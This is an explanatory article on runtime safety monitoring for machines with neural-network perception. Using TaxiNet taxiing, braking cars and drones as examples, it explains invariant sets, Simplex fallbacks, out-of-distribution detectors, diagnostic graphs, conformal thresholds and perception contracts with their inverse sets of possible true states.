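# Runtime safety monitoring of learned perception using sets of possible true states

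## What does a runtime monitor for learned perception have to do?

Runtime safety monitoring means checking a machine while it operates and stepping in before it does harm. Engineers have worked on such monitors for decades, but machines with *learned perception* are a newer and harder case. These are cars, aircraft or robots that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, a program that developers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. Such a network can report that the car ahead is 80 metres away when the real distance is 60. The monitor has to prevent a crash even though nothing on board holds the correct distance to check the report against.

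When a car's perception system reports a distance of 80 metres, a runtime monitor can work out every true distance that could have produced that report and let the car continue only if doing so would be safe at all of them.

### From camera to steering

The machine's *true state*, $x$, consists of the actual values of the quantities that matter for safety, such as its position, its speed and the distance to the next car. A sensor produces a *sensor reading*, $z$, such as a camera image. The *perception module*, usually a neural network, turns that reading into a *perception output*, $y$, which estimates part of the true state. A controller picks an action based on $y$, the machine moves into a new true state, and the cycle repeats.

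Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole loop as one equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ g(h(x_t, e)))$$

From the inside out, $h$ covers the sensor and the network together, $g$ is the controller, and $f$ describes how the vehicle moves. The symbol $e$ stands for the environment, meaning light, fog, rain and anything else that changes the image without changing the state. Most of the difficulty comes from $e$. A car in the same position produces different images at noon and at dusk, and the network may get one of them right and the other badly wrong.

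Researchers in this field keep returning to one test case, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the ground. Its network, TaxiNet, takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers: how far the plane is from the centreline (the cross-track error) and at what angle it points away from it (the heading error). *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a simulated version in full, with a Cessna 208B rolling down a runway at 5 metres per second. If $p$ is the distance from the centreline and $\theta$ the heading error, each time step changes them by

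$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, $L$ the wheelbase and $\phi$ the steering angle. The steering rule is $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, with the network's estimates in place of the real $p$ and $\theta$.

A bad estimate can make the controller steer the plane away from the line. Suppose the plane is 2 metres to one side of the line and pointing straight ahead. With correct values, the rule gives $\phi = -1.48$, which turns the plane back towards the line. If the network instead places the plane 1 metre off on the *other* side, the rule gives $\phi = +0.74$ and the plane steers further away, even though the controller is working as designed.

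The case is still used because it is small enough to analyse completely. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use it in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* to introduce the loop of sensing, perceiving, choosing and acting. The 2026 contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks still includes a benchmark with the Cessna's network (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

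### Why being safe now is not enough

Engineers usually begin by writing down which states count as failures. All other states form the *safe set*. For TaxiNet, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses two limits from an industrial partner. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, beyond which it is off the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of the right heading, beyond which it becomes hard to manoeuvre.

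A monitor has to act before the machine leaves the safe set, because by then it is too late to prevent the failure. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2a = 900/12 = 75$ metres to stop. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, the car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

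What the monitor has to protect is therefore a smaller set. An *invariant set*, $R$, is a set of states that meets two conditions. Every state in it is safe, and from every state in it at least one available action leads to a state that is also in $R$. A machine that starts inside $R$ and always has such an action to hand can stay inside for ever. For the braking car, $R$ contains every combination of distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \geq v^2/2a$. Full braking uses up distance at exactly the rate at which it shortens the stopping distance, so a car that starts inside the set and brakes stays inside it until it stands still. (Names vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the failure-free states the "constraint set" and keep "safe set" for the states from which the machine can stay out of trouble.)

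Few real vehicles have an $R$ that can be written in one line. Finding $R$ for a complicated vehicle takes a lot of computation, and the result often leaves out many states that belong in it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that works without a description of the whole set. It stores an emergency manoeuvre, simulates it forward from the present state, and checks that the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the vehicle can remain, such as parked. However, small errors grow over a long simulation.

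### Handing over to something simpler

The standard way to use an invariant set is called *runtime assurance*, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Simplex has two controllers. One is preferred for its performance, but nobody has been able to verify it. The other, the *fallback*, is a simpler, trusted controller or manoeuvre whose only job is to keep the machine safe. A monitor lets the unverified controller run while the state is well inside the region that the fallback can handle, and switches to the fallback when the state nears the edge of that region.

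*Certified Control* (2021) describes two nested regions of states. The outer region contains the states that are within operating limits and free of accidents. The inner one, the recovery region, contains the states from which the fallback can always regain control while keeping the machine in the outer region. If the handover happens after the machine has left the recovery region, there is no guarantee that the fallback can do this.

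The fallback can be crude. A car can brake to a standstill, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, may fly in a holding circle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller does not have to match the functions of the advanced one. This is much of the appeal, because engineers can verify the small, safe controller once and then change the advanced one often without repeating the proof.

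The idea works in practice, and the "unverified controller" can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

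### No truth to compare with

The Simplex design assumes that the true state is known. Formally, the mechanism in Hobbs and colleagues is a function of the state $x$ and the action that the main controller proposes. The assumption is reasonable where ordinary instruments measure $x$ well. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional monitors are often built on the assumption that the state estimate is accurate.

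The central difficulty in monitoring learned perception is that the monitor has no ground truth to check against. In many other systems, a monitor can read the state and treat the measurement as ground truth. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that while a perception system runs, there is no independent record of whether an object is really there, so a monitor cannot directly detect when the system misses an object or reports one that isn't there.

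The car in the earlier example needs 75 metres to stop. The obstacle is 60 metres away, but the network reports 80. A classical monitor compares 80 with 75 and lets the car continue. The car crashes even though the monitor's rule and proof are correct, because the monitor and the controller both rely on the network's output.

A monitor can sometimes use a simpler sensor that doesn't need a neural network. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a monitor for a mobile factory robot can just compare the braking distance with the laser-measured range to the nearest obstacle. But a road vehicle should stop for a pedestrian and perhaps only slow a little for another moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal isn't enough to distinguish them. Stopping for every object would be safe but impractical. The information the monitor needs is often available only through the kind of network it's supposed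 to check.

Thorough testing beforehand also doesn't remove the need to check the network in operation, as TaxiNet shows. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version in more than 4,000 simulated 30-second runs, with random weather, time of day and starting position. The plane had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

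The failures varied with the time of day, the cloud cover and the plane's position on the runway. The plane tracked well in the late morning and badly in the early morning. Dark cloud made tracking worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The afternoon problem came from the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it as the day went on. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings disappeared. The plane also veered off the runway around 1,400 metres along, where another runway crossed and hid the painted markings. To find out which component caused the failures, the team repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, and all of them passed.

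Retraining on more varied images helped a lot. With the better of two new versions, 83% of runs succeeded and only 0.6% left the runway, but it still failed at the intersection, and the team had to do another round of retraining aimed at that stretch. Such testing is worth doing, but it finds only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include in the search, and a simulator with six adjustable parameters covers far fewer conditions than occur at a real airport.

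Even a good test result gives only the average error, not the error on the image the camera is taking now, in the current light and location. On 11,108 images, the TaxiNet version that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied had a mean error of 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. These averages apply in operation only if the test images resemble what the plane will encounter. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and leave relaxing it to future work.

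### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

A monitor can't check the perception output against the truth, so its designers have to decide what it should check instead. They might want to know whether the sensor reading is unusual, whether the perception output is wrong, or whether the machine is in danger. These questions are easy to confuse, and researchers have often done so.

A network may handle an unusual input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that monitors should be judged by the wrong predictions they catch, rather than by the usual practice of measuring how well they detect inputs unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, build this distinction into their classification of monitors.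 TaxiNet is an example of a network that fails on ordinary inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted heading errors into three classes and counted how often the network confused them on test images that they took to be representative of normal operation. When the plane was truly in class 2, the network put it in class 0 in 37.7% of cases, though those images need not have looked unusual. Fremont and colleagues also found that adding a tyre mark to the simulated runway made almost no difference to TaxiNet, though a detector of visual novelty might well have raised an alarm.

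Perception errors are not always dangerous. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose perception misses another vehicle entirely. The cars will probably collide if the other vehicle is in the way of the planned path, but the mistake has no consequences if that vehicle is somewhere the path never goes. Perception errors are common, and Antonante and colleagues note that a car that made an emergency manoeuvre at every one would hardly get anywhere. A car can also be in danger without any perception error, for example when it is two feet from a wall and has an excellent estimate of the distance.

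A monitor must also raise an alarm early enough for the car to respond, since even a correct alarm can come too late to be useful. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception module that processes ten images a second and loses sight of an object. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres per image, so if the monitor needs ten images to raise an alarm, the car has lost 30 metres of braking distance.

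When Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. This software monitors the input and relies on the human driver as its fallback. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million vehicles. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the regulator was concerned that the software had missed glare and airborne dust, or had warned the driver only immediately before a crash. In many of the crashes under review, the driving system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the software might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that July, *Information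 Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes the possible defect as a failure to detect and alert "with sufficient time to respond".

The question that matters for safety is whether the car is in danger, and answering it doesn't always require knowing the true state exactly. A bound on the perception error can be enough. Suppose engineers can establish that the network's error at this range and in this weather is at most 25 metres. If the network reports a distance of 80 metres, the real distance is between 55 and 105 metres. The car needs 75 metres to stop and may have only 55, so it should already be braking.

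## What can a monitor check without working out the true state?

Establishing a trustworthy bound on perception error, like the 25 metres in the last example, takes a lot of data and several assumptions. Most monitors for learned perception don't use one. They look for signs of trouble in the camera image, inside the network, or in how the network's output compares with other evidence, and they raise an alarm when a sign is strong enough.

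### Unusual images

The cheapest sign to read is the network's own score. A network that sorts images into classes usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An alarm that goes off whenever the largest of these numbers is low works badly, even though they look like probabilities. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave a digit a probability of at least 0.95. Its ten outputs have to add up to one whatever the picture shows, and none of them stands for "not a digit".

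One remedy is to divide the raw scores by a constant $T$, larger than 1, before applying softmax. Suppose that, with three classes, a familiar image gets raw scores of 12, 2 and 1 and a strange one gets 6, 2 and 1. Plain softmax gives top values of 0.9999 and 0.98, which both look certain. With $T = 3$ they become 0.94 and 0.69, and a threshold of 0.8 separates them. In the digit experiment, $T = 3$ and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out a large part of the clothing images without hurting performance on digits.

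Another kind of detector uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train it only on ordinary images, so it tends to rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor compares the rebuilt image with the original and raises an alarm if the difference is large.

Researchers call all of these *out-of-distribution detectors*, because they look for inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that what a machine can do about an unusual input depends on how it is unusual. Fog changes the image but not the objects in it, so cleaning up the image or using a backup sensor may help. Neither helps much with an overturned truck, which the sensors capture clearly but which looks unlike the trucks in the training set. If a dog runs into the road, a network with no "dog" class cannot classify it correctly.

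### Patterns inside the network

A monitor can also check the *activation* of each artificial neuron, which is the number the neuron computes as the network works toward its answer. The designer records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each activation on ordinary data, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new value lies more than $3\sigma$ from $\mu$.

Checking neurons one at a time misses strange combinations. Suppose two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On a new image one of them is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below. Each passes the test separately, although the pair hardly ever occurs. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. For a vector of activations $a$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

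$$d = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

The strange pair has a distance of about 8.9. If both neurons had been two standard deviations *above* their means, the distance would have been about 2.

Cheng and two other colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2018. For each image, their monitor records only whether each neuron in a layer is on or off, as a string of ones and zeros. Before deployment, the designer stores every string that the training data produced. The deployed monitor then raises an alarm if a new string differs from every stored one in more than a chosen number of places. The strings are stored in a compact form, so the time needed for a check grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

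An alarm from such a monitor means that the network is processing the image in a way it never did in training. That may be because the image is unusual or because the developers collected too little data. The alarm isn't evidence of an error of any particular size in metres or degrees.

Some monitors look for error more directly by learning from past failures. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes training a second network on examples where the main network succeeded or failed, so that it can predict failure on new images. One robot used earlier visits to a place to estimate how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and that estimate determined whether it could drive itself. These monitors need examples of the kind of failure they are supposed to predict.

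### Comparing sensors and moments

A wrong output often conflicts with something else the machine has measured. A car with two cameras should see the same pedestrian in both pictures, shifted sideways by an amount that depends on the pedestrian's distance. If the pedestrian appears in only one picture, one of the two detections is probably wrong. Rahman and colleagues also describe a monitor that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to find the edges of the road. The monitor compares these edges with the road area that a neural network has marked out in the camera image.

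A monitor can check the network's output against its earlier outputs from the same sensor, because real objects don't vanish and cars don't jump sideways by ten metres between two images. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, quote such a rule for cyclists. If the network classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still do so with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five images. The monitor raises an alarm if the rule fails.

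Unlike a detector of unusual images, these checks examine the network's output, so they can catch a mistake on an ordinary image. They can miss errors that networks share. For example, two networks trained on similar data may both fail to recognise the same truck, so comparing their outputs would reveal no disagreement.

### Which part is at fault?

When the camera and the lidar disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone developed a way to find out by combining the results of several tests. They use a *diagnostic graph*, which lists the ways each part of a perception system can fail and links each test to the failures it is supposed to reveal.

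A car might have a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion module that merges their two lists of obstacles. One test compares the camera's list with the lidar's, and another compares the camera's list with the merged one. If both tests fail, a faulty camera detector would explain both results, provided the fusion module can still produce a correct list. Otherwise, at least two parts must be faulty, such as the lidar detector and the fusion module. The basic method always chooses the smallest set of failures that explains the results, so it identifies the camera detector as faulty.

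Real tests are unreliable, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. Let $f_i$ be 1 if failure $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Let $d_i$ be the chance that the test detects failure $i$ when it is present, and $a_i$ the chance of a false alarm when it is absent. The test then passes with probability

$$\Pr(\text{pass} \mid f) = \prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}$$

If $d_i = 0.9$ and $a_i = 0.05$ for both the camera and the lidar, and only the camera is faulty, the test comparing them still has a $0.1 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, chance of passing. The monitor searches for the combination of failures that best fits all the test results and the known frequency of each failure.

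The number of simultaneous failures such a graph can identify depends heavily on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues built one with 18 tests for obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. If every test were perfect, the method would correctly identify any combination of up to five failures. The limit falls to three if a test may pass when all the failures it covers occur together, as when two networks make the same mistake. If a test may miss any failure at all, the method can't guarantee identifying even one. Engineers are most likely to need a guarantee for tests of this last kind, because they are the easiest to build.

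The method still did well in simulation, in scenes that included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The probabilistic version correctly judged 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent, and did better on wrong outputs (96.7%) than on faulty modules (83.0%). But most failures are absent most of the time, which makes accuracy look better than it is, and the method missed about a third of the failures that were present (67% recall). A simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at detecting that something was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic version.

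In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped briefly when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar detector also missed the deer, so the camera and lidar outputs were consistent with each other and the test passed.

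The car hit the deer despite the alarm because the alarm wasn't connected to the brakes. The diagnostic graph identifies failures, and its designers left responding to them for future work.

### An alarm with a way out

The right response isn't always obvious. A delivery drone that loses its obstacle detector can land, but not if it is above a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem by designing the alarm and the planner together. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

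The engineers choose how much perception error the planner has to tolerate. They also choose a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. For the drone, this could be the set of states in which it has landed away from the road. A recovery set is an invariant set, but the controller that keeps the machine inside it may use only simple, reliable measurements, such as speed.

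At every step, the planner looks for two plans that begin with the same action. One continues the task. The other is a fallback that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every perception error within the chosen limit and every gust of wind within an assumed range. The machine takes the shared first action and, if the alarm goes off at the next step, switches to the fallback. The planner computed the fallback before the alarm, so a sudden bad estimate can't corrupt it.

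In simulation, this changed how the drone flew even when nothing was wrong. As it approached the road, it slowed down and kept open the option of landing on the near side. It crossed only when the planner had found a fallback that reached the far side. With a simpler planner that looked for a landing spot only after perception had failed, the drone came down on the road.

All this depends on the alarm going off in time. Sinha and colleagues set its threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that uses the ranking of past examples and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. They record trial runs in which the true state is known and, for each run, note the score an out-of-distribution detector gave when the perception error first exceeded the limit. To miss at most about 10% of failures, for example, they would set the threshold so that about 10% of the recorded scores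 lie below it. If a new failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has about a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

With $N$ recorded failures and a chosen miss rate $\delta$, the guarantee for the whole system is

$$\Pr(\text{safe throughout}) \geq 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{N+1} - D$$

Here $D$ measures how much the failures in operation differ from the recorded ones. The detector's quality doesn't appear in the formula, but a useless detector would score good and bad images about the same. The threshold would then have to be so low that the alarm would go off nearly all the time, leaving the machine safe but able to do almost no work.

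The guarantee needs few examples, with at least 9 recorded failures for a total risk of 10% and 99 for a risk of 1%. Its weak point is $D$, which is zero if the conditions and the controller stay the same. If either changes, nobody can bound $D$ tightly.

Sinha and colleagues tested the system on an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the same task as TaxiNet's. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and then simulated rain, snow and darkness. The error limits were 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. The detector was an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it. With the risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

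More than 80% of the runs that the alarm cut short would otherwise have ended in failure. The rest were stopped unnecessarily. Alarms almost never occurred without an excessive perception error, so most of the unnecessary stops must have followed real errors that would not have caused a failure. The design also had no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Errors that change the outcome

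An error beyond the limit can be harmless. When TaxiNet's plane is 2 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the correct steering angle is $-1.48$. If the network estimates that the plane is only 0.5 metres from the line, its error is 1.5 metres, which is over the 1.3-metre limit. But the steering rule then gives $-0.37$, so the plane still turns towards the line, though more gently. An error of 1.5 metres in the other direction would make the plane turn back more sharply. An error can also be harmless because it is too brief to matter, or because it makes a car brake early instead of late.

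*System-level monitors* are designed to flag only the errors that would change the outcome. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents one called SPARQ, a neural network. Its inputs are the scene as the car perceives it, the car's planned path, and a report from another monitor that the car has missed a vehicle at a certain position and speed. SPARQ classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical and, if the plan is bad, picks a better one from a batch of alternatives. It can assess about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds.

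To train and test it, the researchers took recorded traffic from Las Vegas and deleted a vehicle from the scene, or sometimes added a missed one. A planner made plans for the scene with the vehicle missing. The researchers then scored those plans in the scene with the vehicle present, using a ranked set of traffic rules with collision avoidance at the top, and treated the scores as the right answers.

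SPARQ reached 90% accuracy and 90% recall, averaged over the three classes of plan. These figures measure how often SPARQ agreed with the rule-based scores, not how often it detected a perception failure, because the test supplied the missing vehicle's position and speed. SPARQ missed 8% of the safety-critical plans (92% recall), and 28% of the plans it classed as safety-critical were false alarms (72% precision).

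That is still a large improvement on assuming the worst. One method that Chakraborty and colleagues used for comparison works out everywhere the missed vehicle could go and rejects any plan that enters that region. It caught 99% of the dangerous plans, but 70% of its alarms were false. In one test scene, SPARQ suggested changing lanes to the left, while the worst-case method would have accepted only a complete stop.

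A system-level monitor can thus judge whether a known mistake matters, but something else has to find the mistake and estimate the true position of whatever the car missed.

Later work has continued to shift from single images to whole episodes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that alarms based on individual inputs don't fully capture failures in robots that act on their own outputs, because errors at successive steps are related and small ones can build up. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tracks the progress of a robot's task instead of checking its perception module. In 40 real packing trials, it detected 15 of 18 failures with no false triggers, and the robot recovered autonomously from 13 of them. The sample is small and covers only one packing task, but the experiment tested the alarm and recovery together on a real robot, whereas the taxiing study tested them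 together only in simulation.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a safety margin, which is more useful than a measure of strangeness. The monitor uses recent images to estimate the margin, such as the smallest clearance to a pedestrian over the last few seconds. It then subtracts an allowance for its own error to get a lower bound on the true margin that holds with a chosen probability. The bounds held at the promised rate on real driving data from Waymo. However, this method requires the monitor to estimate physical quantities such as distance, rather than only look for signs of trouble.

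### Two difficult images

Suppose a network reports that an ordinary car 60 metres ahead on a clear afternoon is 80 metres away. The image resembles thousands in the training set, so an out-of-distribution detector gives it a low score, and the pattern of activations is probably familiar too. If the network overestimates by 20 metres in every image, the reported distance shrinks smoothly as the car approaches, so the checks over time also pass. A radar would expose the error at once. Apollo's tests, for example, fail when two sensors place an object more than 2.5 metres apart. On a car with only cameras and one network, the monitors in this section might all miss the error.

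Suppose snow has fallen on the grass beside a runway but the painted markings remain clear. The network still estimates the aircraft's position to within 20 centimetres. The autoencoder, which was trained only on images from clear mornings, reconstructs the white grass poorly. This sets off the alarm, and the aircraft stops unnecessarily.

No threshold handles both images correctly. The harmless snow image scores higher than the dangerous grey car image, so any threshold that accepts the snow also accepts the car. The score measures how unusual an image is rather than how dangerous the situation is, so a better detector of unusual images would make the problem worse by scoring the snow even higher and the car even lower.

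### When the error bound is wrong

There is a good case for these monitors even on a machine that can work out a set of possible true states, because the set can leave out the true state when the data behind it don't cover the current conditions. Suppose engineers measured the network's errors in clear weather and concluded that they never exceed 25 metres. Then dust blows across the road, and the network reports 130 metres when the real distance is 60. The set runs from 105 to 155 metres. The car needs 75 metres to stop, so every state in the set looks safe, but the car can't stop within the real distance.

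An out-of-distribution detector could catch this even though nobody has measured the network's errors in dust. It needs no model of how images relate to distances, because it only checks whether the image differs from those taken in clear weather. A comparison with radar could also catch it. The tests in a diagnostic graph treat each module as a black box, so engineers can add them without knowing how the network works. In the Apollo experiments, nearly all the methods for interpreting those tests ran in less than 4 milliseconds.

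Fallback-Safe MPC already divides the work between a planner and an alarm. While the alarm is silent, the planner prepares for every true state within the error limit around the network's estimate. The alarm is meant to go off when the true state falls outside that limit.

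## Which true states are consistent with what the system saw?

The earlier examples used a single error limit, such as 25 metres, to turn each perception output into a set of possible true states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from the observation that perception error varies significantly with the system's state. Distance estimates from a camera, for example, may be accurate for nearby cars but poor for distant ones. A single limit for a real network would have to cover the worst case, so it would be much too loose everywhere else.

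### Perception contracts

As before, the perception output is $y = h(x, e)$, so one true state can produce many outputs as the environment $e$ changes. A *perception contract* is a map $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of outputs. Miao and colleagues define it for an invariant set $R$ and a chosen set $E$ of environments, with two conditions:

$$\text{containment:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x)\ \text{ for every } x \in R \text{ and } e \in E$$

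$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R\ \text{ for every } x \in R \text{ and } y \in M(x)$$

Containment, which many papers call conformance, means that $M(x)$ includes every output the network can report in state $x$. Correctness means that the controller $g$ keeps the machine inside $R$ whichever output in $M(x)$ it receives. Enlarging $M(x)$ makes containment easier to satisfy but correctness harder.

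If both conditions hold, the machine is safe. It starts in $R$ and the network's output lies in $M(x)$, so the controller's action leads to another state in $R$. The same argument applies at the next step.

How much error a system can tolerate and still behave correctly depends on its state. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car keeping its lane. The car can tolerate a fairly large mistake about its position when it is in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, but near the edge a much smaller mistake could take it out of the lane.

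### Turning the contract round

Engineers can check correctness before the car drives, because the check covers every state in $R$ and they don't need to know which one a real car will be in. A monitor can't use $M$ this way, because it would have to look up $M(x)$ at the car's true state, which is unknown on the road. Astorga and colleagues propose monitoring a network against its contract, but only where special sensors can measure the true state.

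A monitor does know $y$, so it needs a map that starts from there. The *inverse contract* collects every state in which the contract allows the output $y$:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

If containment holds, this set always includes the true state. The proof takes three lines:

1. Let the true state be $x \in R$ and the environment $e \in E$, so that the network reports $y = h(x,e)$.
2. By containment, $y \in M(x)$.
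3. By the definition of the inverse, $x \in M^{-1}(y)$.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and its contract in metres is $M(x) = [0.9x - 1,\ 1.2x + 2]$. If the network reports 20 metres, a true distance $x$ is possible only if $0.9x - 1 \leq 20 \leq 1.2x + 2$, so the consistent set is $[15, 23.3]$. If the car needs at least 18 metres to stop, a monitor that uses only the point estimate of 20 metres lets it continue, but a monitor that checks the whole set does not, because the obstacle may be only 15 metres away.

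The monitor needs the range of true distances that could lead to an output of 20 metres. It's easy to put 20 into the contract by mistake, but this gives $M(20) = [17, 26]$, the range of outputs the network could give if the true distance were 20 metres. If the car needed 16 metres to stop, a monitor using $M(20)$ would let it continue when it should not.

The three-line proof uses containment but not correctness, so it still applies when correctness fails for the existing controller, which is the only case where a monitor is needed. Suppose the car is 18.5 metres from the obstacle, moves 1 metre per step, and has a controller that brakes only when the reported distance is below 18. $M(18.5)$ runs from 15.65 to 24.2 metres, so the network may report 20. The controller then doesn't brake, and one step later the car has 17.5 metres left but needs 18 to stop. This contract fails the correctness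 condition, but a monitor can still use its inverse to prevent the crash.

### From lane keeping to landing

The first contracts, not yet called that, started from correctness. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated electric car that kept its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in images. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into regions and, in each region, used linear regression to find the network's typical output for a given true value, including any systematic bias. A solver then searched for the output closest to this typical value that would make the controller take the car out of the invariant set. $M(x)$ was a ball around the typical value, with a radius just short of the distance to that output.

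A contract built this way satisfies correctness by construction, but Hsieh and colleagues could only measure containment. Over 90% of the network's outputs fell inside the ball for some conditions, while the match was poor in other parts of the state space. They warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled test conditions uniformly and conditions in real driving may be distributed quite differently.

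Astorga and colleagues introduced the term "perception contract" and a general theory. Their method alternates between two programs. One proposes a contract that covers all the recorded outputs, and the other looks for a case in which the contract would let the car leave the invariant set. They state that nobody can formally prove containment, because there is no formal specification of which images go with which true state.

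Objects of known shape are an exception. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) covers flat targets such as stop signs and runway markings, which have a fixed geometry that a pedestrian lacks. The paper uses the target's geometry and the camera's settings to compute the image that the camera should produce at each position and angle, and from this proves a limit on the network's error. The limit applies only within a bounded region, when the whole target is in view and the real image differs from the computed one by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise.

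For aircraft, the algorithm in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead starts by fitting $M$ to data so that it contains a chosen share of the network's outputs. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach if the network produced any output that $M$ allows. If some of those states break the safety requirement, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, drops environments in which the network performs badly, and fits $M$ again. It stops when it finds either a contract that proves the requirement is met or a counterexample.

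One test of the algorithm used a simulated landing in which the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun varied. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had produced a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining environments met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the discarded ones broke it. The safe environments didn't form a simple range. In near-normal light, some sun angles produced glare that hid the runway's features from the network, but in dimmer surroundings the same angles supplied light that the network needed. In a second test, with a racing drone, the contract contained only 72.4% of the sampled outputs, but the drone met the requirement in all 20 runs inside the chosen environments and broke it in 19 of 20 outside them.

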